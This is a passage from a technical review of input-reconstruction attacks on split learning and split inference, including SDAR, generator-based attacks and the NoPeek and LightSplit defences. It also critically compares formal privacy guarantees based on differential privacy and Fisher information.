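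In PCAT, which Xinben Gao and Lan Zhang published in 2023, a passive server uses labelled auxiliary data to train a substitute for the client's layers and a decoder for the substitute's output. Unlike UnSplit, PCAT also uses the server's own half of the network. That half has learned to work with the client's activations, so a substitute that also works with it should produce similar activations.

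### SDAR

Zhu, Luo and colleagues developed a similar idea much further in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested their attack, SDAR (Simulator Decoding with Adversarial Regularization), on networks that are harder to invert than those in earlier work, mainly ResNet-20, with up to 15 of its 20 layers on the client. On ResNet-20, they found that UnSplit's reconstructions were unrecognisable and PCAT's were poor at the deeper cuts.

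The server first trains a simulator $\tilde{f}$ of the client's layers. It feeds auxiliary images $X'$ through the simulator and then through its own layers $f_s$, which it holds fixed, and adjusts the simulator so that the combined network predicts the auxiliary labels $Y'$. At the same time, it trains a decoder to recover $X'$ from the simulator's output. These two steps alone fail when the network is split at a deep layer. The combined network classifies the auxiliary images well, but the simulator represents them differently from the client's layers, so a decoder that works almost perfectly on the simulator's output produces blurs from the client's activations.

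SDAR corrects this with two discriminators. One, $D_1$, learns to distinguish the client's activations from the simulator's, and the simulator learns to fool it:

$$L_{\tilde{f}} = \mathrm{CCE}\big(Y', f_s(\tilde{f}(X'))\big) - \lambda_1 \log D_1(\tilde{f}(X'))$$

The other, $D_2$, learns to distinguish real auxiliary images from images decoded from the client's activations $Z$. The decoder $g$ minimises

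$$L_g = \mathrm{MSE}\big(X', g(\tilde{f}(X'))\big) - \lambda_2 \log D_2(g(Z))$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of fooling each discriminator. Feature-space hijacking uses a discriminator to train the client to produce activations that resemble the server's features, whereas SDAR trains the server's simulator to imitate the client. SDAR does not change what the client receives, so SplitGuard has nothing to detect.

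On CIFAR-10 at the 15-layer cut, SDAR had an MSE of 0.0212, compared with 0.0568 for PCAT, and its images looked only slightly worse than those from hijacking. Most of the improvement came from $D_1$. Without it, the error rose to 0.0579, while removing only $D_2$ raised it to 0.0234.

The attack also works when the server knows less about the client. The error was 0.0297 when the auxiliary data was a twentieth the size of the client's dataset, and 0.0258 when the simulator's architecture differed from that of the client's model. In U-shaped split learning, SDAR also inferred about 98% of the hidden labels on CIFAR-10. It mainly requires labelled auxiliary data whose classes all occur in the client's data. To attack a hospital, the server would need scans with the same diagnoses, which it may or may not be able to get.

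### SDAR against NoPeek

Zhu and colleagues tested NoPeek on CIFAR-100 at the same deep cut. They weighted distance correlation by $\alpha$ and the classification loss by $1 - \alpha$. The attacker knew about the defence and added the same penalty to its simulator, which makes this a demanding test.

| $\alpha$ | Attack MSE | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0220 | 96.32% |
| 0.1 | 0.0257 | 96.31% |
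| 0.2 | 0.0314 | 94.83% |
| 0.4 | 0.0414 | 94.31% |
| 0.8 | 0.0433 | 74.57% |

The paper concludes that decorrelation "is not a viable defense against SDAR", because the reconstructions remain visibly effective at a weight of 0.8 and because larger weights reduce accuracy too much. The second reason applies only to the last row. At 0.4, the attacker's error is already 88% higher than without NoPeek, and accuracy is two percentage points lower. Raising the weight to 0.8 lowers accuracy by almost 20 more points and increases the error by 0.0019, which is about the size of the variation between runs, so a client would choose 0.4. These accuracies are on the training data, though, and the drop on new images could be different.

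It is harder to say whether a weight of 0.4 protects anyone. An image filled with CIFAR-100's average colour would have an MSE of about 0.07, so an MSE of 0.0414 means that the attacker still recovers a good deal of each picture. The published samples cover only weights of 0 and 0.8. If the images at 0.8 are recognisable, those at 0.4 probably are too, since their error is slightly lower. But the same paper describes PCAT as struggling to produce reasonable images at a cut where its MSE on CIFAR-10 was 0.0382. This doesn't refute the authors' judgement, because the datasets differ and two images with the same error can look very different. It does show that the MSE figures aren't enough to settle the question. A better test would be whether people or a classifier can identify what is in the reconstructions.

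NoPeek did much better than the other training changes in the paper. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the reconstruction error only to 0.0250 at a rate of 0.8, while the model's accuracy fell to 40.19%. Penalties on large weights made almost no difference. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the authors': NoPeek makes SDAR's reconstructions considerably less accurate with little loss of model accuracy, but it doesn't stop the attack.

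### LightSplit

In the *LightSplit* (2026) defence, the client removes information from its activations before sending them. It multiplies its $d$ activations by a fixed random matrix that reduces them to $k$ numbers, and the server maps these back to $d$ dimensions before running its layers. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $k = 512$, the client sends an eighth as much data. The information in the other 3,584 dimensions never reaches the server, even though the server knows the matrix. An optional compaction penalty pulls the activations of images in the same class towards their average, so that they still reveal the class but reveal less about the individual image.

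LightSplit tests SDAR against the U-shaped version on CIFAR-10. The table shows the attack's MSE at SDAR's shallowest and deepest standard cuts, which leave 9 and 15 layers on the client.

| Compression | Compaction weight | MSE, 9 layers | MSE, 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.0076 | 0.0232 |
| 8 times | 0 | 0.0163 | 0.0303 |
| 8 times | 0.1 | 0.0191 | 0.1100 |
| 32 times | 0 | 0.0243 | 0.0998 |
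| 32 times | 0.1 | 0.1486 | 0.0735 |

A plain image in CIFAR-10's average colour would have an error of about 0.06, so the attack did worse than guessing that image in the settings where its error was higher. Eightfold compression alone is a much weaker defence. At the shallow cut it doubled the error to only 0.0163, still lower than SDAR's error on an undefended network at the deep cut.

It is unclear how much the stronger settings reduce accuracy. In separate tests on CIFAR-10, eightfold compression reduced accuracy from 87.24% to 83.50%, and 32-fold compression reduced it to 82.03%. But those tests used ResNet-18, a far larger network than the one SDAR attacked. In the paper's UnSplit tests, two MNIST networks with strong compression and compaction failed to learn, classifying at about chance. A network that has learned nothing may also produce activations that are hard to decode, so a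 high attack error shows a useful defense only if the same network still classifies well.

LightSplit has no formal privacy guarantee. The paper cites NoPeek but doesn't test it, arguing that adaptive attackers can defeat such defences, with SDAR as evidence, and that NoPeek doesn't reduce the amount of data sent. A fair comparison would run SDAR against LightSplit and NoPeek on the same network, with both defences tuned to the same accuracy.

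## Reconstruction attacks on trained models, 2021 to 2026

After training, the client and server can keep the network split and use it on new inputs, which is called split inference. The client sends the activations for each input, and the server finishes the calculation without returning gradients. The client's layers no longer change, so the server can't steer them towards decodable activations, as it can in feature-space hijacking.

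Fixed layers also help the attacker. Unless the client adds noise, the same input always gives the same activations, so pairs of inputs and activations stay useful as long as the model is in service. These pairs are often easy to collect, because anyone with a copy of the client's layers can run their own images through them. The server may well have a copy, since it often supplied the model. SDAR, the training-time attack by Zhu and colleagues, had to build an imitation of the client's layers, but someone attacking a trained model can often use the real ones.

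### Noise and NoPeek on handwritten digits

Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks*, tested NoPeek against an attacker of this kind. They trained a small classifier on 40,000 MNIST digits, then trained a decoder on 5,000 other digits paired with their activations. They compared NoPeek with a simpler defence, in which the client adds fresh random noise to the activations each time it uses the trained model. A client can add noise without retraining or the server's cooperation.

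As the NoPeek weight rose to 0.5, the decoder produced clean digits of the right class but without individual features such as slant. Noise instead blurred the digits, leaving their broad structure visible at a scale of 0.5 and nothing recognisable at 1.0. Titcombe and colleagues concluded that the two defences hide different information and that a client should combine them.

They recommend NoPeek for a model that detects disease, where the class must stay private, and noise for face recognition, where the individual's identity must. But their NoPeek reconstructions showed the class clearly and hid the individual, which suggests the opposite choice. In basic split inference, neither defence can hide the diagnosis from the server that computes it.

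The defences also interfere with each other. With a NoPeek weight of 0.5 and no noise, the classifier was 97.90% accurate and the distance correlation between images and activations was 0.368. Adding noise at a scale of 0.5 during training lowered accuracy only to 97.38% but raised the distance correlation to 0.437, possibly because the network learned to make its activations stand out from the noise. When the client added noise only after training, accuracy fell faster at higher NoPeek weights. Titcombe and colleagues think this is because NoPeek packs the activations closer together, so the same amount of noise disturbs them more. They still considered combining the defences feasible, but showed reconstructions only for each defence separately.

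The attacker needed little data or knowledge. Without a defence, a decoder trained on 250 pairs revealed the class of every sample digit except the 4 and the 8, and 1,250 pairs recovered many individual details. A decoder trained on 5,000 handwritten letters from the EMNIST collection, with no digits, produced blurrier images, but the digits were still readable. Titcombe and colleagues mention no defence in the EMNIST test, so the result is evidence about split inference in general rather than about NoPeek.

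### The MIT group's own tests

Raskar's group turned to trained models in the same year. In NoPeek-Infer, Vepakomma and colleagues train the whole network on the data holder's premises with the distance correlation penalty, and split it only afterwards. The server therefore never receives activations from the early epochs and has no training gradients to manipulate. But the data holder has to do all the training itself, including much of the computation that split learning would have spared a small hospital.

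Vepakomma and colleagues report that activations of face images resisted reconstruction while the network kept good classification accuracy. As in 2019, they measure leakage by distance correlation, which the training itself lowers. They also released their trained models for other researchers to attack.

*Computational Privacy with Split Learning* (Zhang, 2021), an MIT thesis that Raskar supervised, compares defences under different assumptions about the attacker. Its benchmark varies the number of leaked input-activation pairs and whether the attacker knows the model's weights and the general distribution of the data. It measures reconstruction quality and how accurately an attacker can predict a sensitive attribute, which the 2020 NoPeek experiments on hiding race did not test directly. Zhang also proposes new training changes and compares them with existing defences.

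Singh, Sharma and colleagues extended this kind of comparison in *SIMBA*, a benchmark they presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2024, with Raskar as last author. It lets researchers run different defences, reconstruction methods and measures of success under the same conditions, and it groups attackers by what they know beforehand. The team released the code, trained models and a dataset of protected activations. Shared conditions matter for NoPeek in particular, because its published results come from different networks, cuts and penalty weights. The group's premise had also changed since 2018, when the "No Peek" survey ranked methods by leakage without measuring it. *Split Inference* (Singh, 2024), the Media Lab's summary of the benchmark, makes measuring leakage to untrusted parties the central question.

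### Attacks that use image generators

Newer attacks avoid the blurred results of a plain decoder by adding a generative model trained to generate realistic images. Chen and Li (2024), in *DIA diffusion based inverse network attack on collaborative inference*, used a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise. Compared with earlier attacks, theirs reduced mean squared error by an average of 30% on convolutional networks and 84% on vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

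Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, tested NoPeek against an attack of this type, which they call progressive feature optimization (PFO). The attacker knows the client's weights and has a face generator trained on other people's photographs. The attack first searches for a generator input whose image produces activations close to the observed ones. It then adjusts the generator's internal features block by block, from the overall layout of the face to the fine detail, and limits each adjustment so the result still looks like a face.

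The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA faces and cut at the shallowest of three points. GLASS is an earlier attack that also uses a face generator. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR) in decibels. A score 10 decibels higher means a tenth of the mean squared error, so lower scores mean better protection.

| Defence | GLASS | PFO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 33.1 |
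| NoPeek | 21.2 | 22.4 |
| DISCO | 28.9 | 31.2 |
| Siamese defence | 28.8 | 29.1 |

NoPeek gave by far the best protection of the three defences. It increased PFO's squared error about twelvefold, to roughly its level at the deepest cut without a defence (21.8 decibels). Qiu and colleagues concluded that NoPeek "still maintains effectiveness to some extent".

There are two reasons for caution about this result. Qiu and colleagues describe NoPeek as adversarial training, in which the client's layers learn to defeat a decoder trained alongside them, but NoPeek has no such decoder. They set NoPeek's trade-off weight to 5 but don't give the loss function, so it is unclear whether they tested the distance correlation penalty or something else under the same name. They also don't report how accurately the defended network classified faces, so the defense's effect on accuracy is unknown.

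*What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the combination of noise and NoPeek that Titcombe and colleagues had recommended. The attack was tested on ImageNet photographs instead of digits. The attacker doesn't know the client's weights or architecture and has only 4,096 input-activation pairs. One network converts the activations into the compressed code used by a pre-trained image model. A second network, adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion, corrects the code in a single step, and the image model decodes it into a picture.

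At a shallow cut in ResNet-50, the defence lowered the attack's score from 30.0 to 27.7 decibels, which means about 70% more squared error. A separate classifier recognised the correct object in 62.2% of the reconstructions with the defence and 71.3% without it. Most of the content therefore survived, even though this attacker knew much less than the one in Qiu and colleagues' test.

The two 2025 tests also produced different results for DISCO, a 2021 defence from Raskar's group that suppresses selected parts of the activations. DISCO barely weakened PFO, but against Ren and colleagues' attack it protected slightly better than noise and NoPeek together, with 59.0% of reconstructions recognisable. Neither comparison reports the accuracy of the defended classifiers, so the rankings may mainly reflect how strongly each team set each defence.

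Reconstruction attacks extend beyond images. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) uses activation matching to reconstruct the client's input to large language models split between a device and a server.

### Why ordinary differential privacy fits badly

Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues (2023), with Raskar as last author, point out a limit of testing defences with simulated attackers in *Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release*: activations that withstand today's decoder may not withstand a better one. They wanted a guarantee that holds whatever algorithm the attacker uses, and differential privacy was the obvious candidate.

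Training the network with differential privacy limits what the finished weights reveal about the training records, but it doesn't protect the activations of a patient who arrives later and was never in the training set. *Power Mechanism* (2025) notes that DP-Adam, a private training method, gives no theoretical guarantee for activations. To provide one, the client would have to make each set of activations private separately, which is known as local differential privacy.

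The local definition treats any two inputs as neighbours, so the activations of a cat and a lorry must be almost as hard to tell apart as those of two similar cats. But the server has to tell them apart to classify them correctly. Singh and colleagues call it "impossible" to get both good privacy and good accuracy this way.

A short calculation shows how far that is true. If $\delta = 0$ and there are $K$ equally common classes, the definition limits a classifier's accuracy to

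$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + K - 1}$$

With ten classes, the limit is 23% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 94% at $\varepsilon = 5$, so the objection is decisive only for strong guarantees. In practice, performance suffers more than the formula suggests, because the client has to hide a whole list of activations rather than a single label. *Shielding Latent Face Representations From Privacy Attacks* (2025) found that this kind of noise protected age, gender and other attributes in face data but made face recognition worse.

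### A guarantee for similar inputs

Singh and colleagues apply the differential privacy inequality only to similar inputs. A mechanism has $(\varepsilon, \delta, R)$-reconstruction privacy if the inequality holds for any two inputs at most a distance $R$ apart.

An attacker may learn that a picture shows a young man with a beard but should struggle to tell which of many similar pictures it was. Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity, so the client first converts each image into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers, and measures $R$ in the embedding space, where similar images lie close together.

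The noise has to match how strongly the client's layers respond to small changes in the input. The worst case over all possible inputs would require far too much noise, so the method checks only the surroundings of the input at hand:

1. The client proposes a limit $\Delta$ on how fast the activations can change as the embedding changes. Singh and colleagues use the average over the training data plus three standard deviations.
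2. It finds the largest neighbourhood of the input in which the limit holds, and takes half its radius as a safety margin.
3. It adds noise to this margin, since the margin itself depends on private data. If the noisy margin is too small, the client sends nothing.
4. Otherwise it sends the activations with added noise of scale $\Delta/\varepsilon$.

They prove that the whole procedure satisfies the definition with $2\varepsilon$ and $\delta/2$. However, the noise in the last step is enough only when $R$ is at most 1, because two inputs at distance $R$ can have activations up to $\Delta R$ apart. A larger radius needs noise of scale $\Delta R/\varepsilon$.

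The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the client's layers, the embedding and the procedure, and can query them without limit. It doesn't hide which neighbourhood an input belongs to or cover training data. The table shows percentage accuracy for a plain encoder, which corresponds to ordinary split learning, and for the combination of training methods that Singh and colleagues judged best overall. That combination includes adversarial training, which made the client's layers less sensitive to their input.

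| | No guarantee | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 5$ | $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 93.0 | 42.8 | 67.3 | 88.3 | 92.1 |
| MNIST, combined | 92.1 | 51.4 | 75.1 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain | 77.9 | 22.8 | 35.5 | 60.5 | 72.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, combined | 70.6 | 37.1 | 55.4 | 67.8 | 69.5 |
| UTKFace, plain | 72.4 | 61.7 | 67.3 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
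| UTKFace, combined | 71.2 | 65.0 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the combined method reaches 51.4% on MNIST, well above the 23% limit for ordinary local differential privacy, because its privacy guarantee is weaker. The loss of accuracy is still severe at that level. It is small at $\varepsilon = 10$, but $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, so under the formula one of two similar inputs can be 22,000 times as likely as the other to produce a given output. Protecting the faces appears to reduce accuracy only slightly, partly because guessing already gives 50.2%. The published accuracies also don't come with a value of $R$, without which $\varepsilon$ is little guide to the strength of the protection.

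The calculation took 2 seconds per MNIST image and 3.5 seconds per face on an ordinary processor. It works only for networks that use ReLU. Singh and colleagues didn't include NoPeek in their comparison, though a client could apply the same procedure to a NoPeek network.

### Fisher information

Another way to get a guarantee is to calculate the smallest error an attacker could make. Suppose the client sends $z = x + \text{noise}$, where the noise is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. An attacker could use $z$ as the estimate of $x$. This estimate is unbiased (right on average), and its mean squared error is $\sigma^2$. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, shows that no unbiased estimate can do better. The bound is the reciprocal of the Fisher information of $z$ about $x$, which is $1/\sigma^2$ here. If the client doubled $x$ before adding the noise, the information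 would be $4/\sigma^2$ and the bound would fall to $\sigma^2/4$.

NoPeek trains a network that adds no noise, so $\sigma^2$ is zero and so is the bound, however low the distance correlation. The theorem therefore can't rule out a successful attack, though it doesn't prove that one will succeed. Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, likewise list distance correlation as easy to compute but without a bound on the attacker's error. They also cite experiments in which distance correlation closely tracked the success of attacks, so it can still be a useful warning sign.

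A client that adds noise to a NoPeek network gets a bound on privacy leakage, but NoPeek doesn't necessarily improve it. The bound depends on how sensitive the activations are to the input, which distance correlation doesn't measure. For example, stretching one feature can lower the distance correlation while making the activations more sensitive.

Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, applied the bound to whole networks. If $J$ is the matrix that records how each activation changes with each of the $d$ input values, then

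$$\text{average squared error} \ge \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\mathrm{Tr}(J^{\top}J)}$$

The client chooses the bound it wants and solves for $\sigma$. Maeng and colleagues found that a bound of 10 stopped their attack on CIFAR-10 at every cut they tried. The table shows how this affected the accuracy of a ResNet-18, which was 93.08% without noise. The last column gives the results when they also compressed the activations and trained the network to need less noise.

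| Cut | Accuracy with noise alone | Accuracy with both improvements |
|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 9.86% | 13.57% |
| Middle | 17.75% | 86.93% |
| Late | 91.33% | 90.24% |

The protection causes almost no loss of accuracy when the network is split at the late layer, but the attack had failed there even with very little noise. With the split after the first layer, which saves the client the most work, the protected classifier is barely better than guessing.

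The bound also covers only unbiased attackers, but real attackers are usually biased because they know what images look like and lean towards likely ones. If $x$ has mean zero and variance 1 across the population, and $\sigma^2 = 1$, an attacker who halves $z$ has an average squared error of 0.5, below the bound of 1. Maeng and colleagues acknowledge this and argue from experiments that inputs that are hard for an unbiased attacker to reconstruct are also hard for biased ones.

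Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, tried to make split learning workable with a very shallow cut. The client deletes the coarse visual patterns that people use to recognise an image, trains its layers to make different images' activations more alike, and then adds noise calculated from a Fisher-based bound. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 73.29% accurate and a trained decoder had a mean squared error of 0.0843, on pixel values from −1 to 1. Without the noise the error was 0.0826, so almost all the measured protection came from the first two steps, which carry no guarantee.

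They compared this method with NoPeek and three other defences and found that it gave the best balance of accuracy and reconstruction error on both CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Unlike Qiu and colleagues, they state NoPeek's loss correctly. But they tried penalty weights only from 0.5 to 0.9, whereas Qiu and colleagues used a weight of 5, so the comparison doesn't show what a stronger penalty would achieve at such a shallow cut. They also list 0.94 milliseconds per image for NoPeek and 0.26 for the client's layers alone, although NoPeek changes only training and should add no time at inference.
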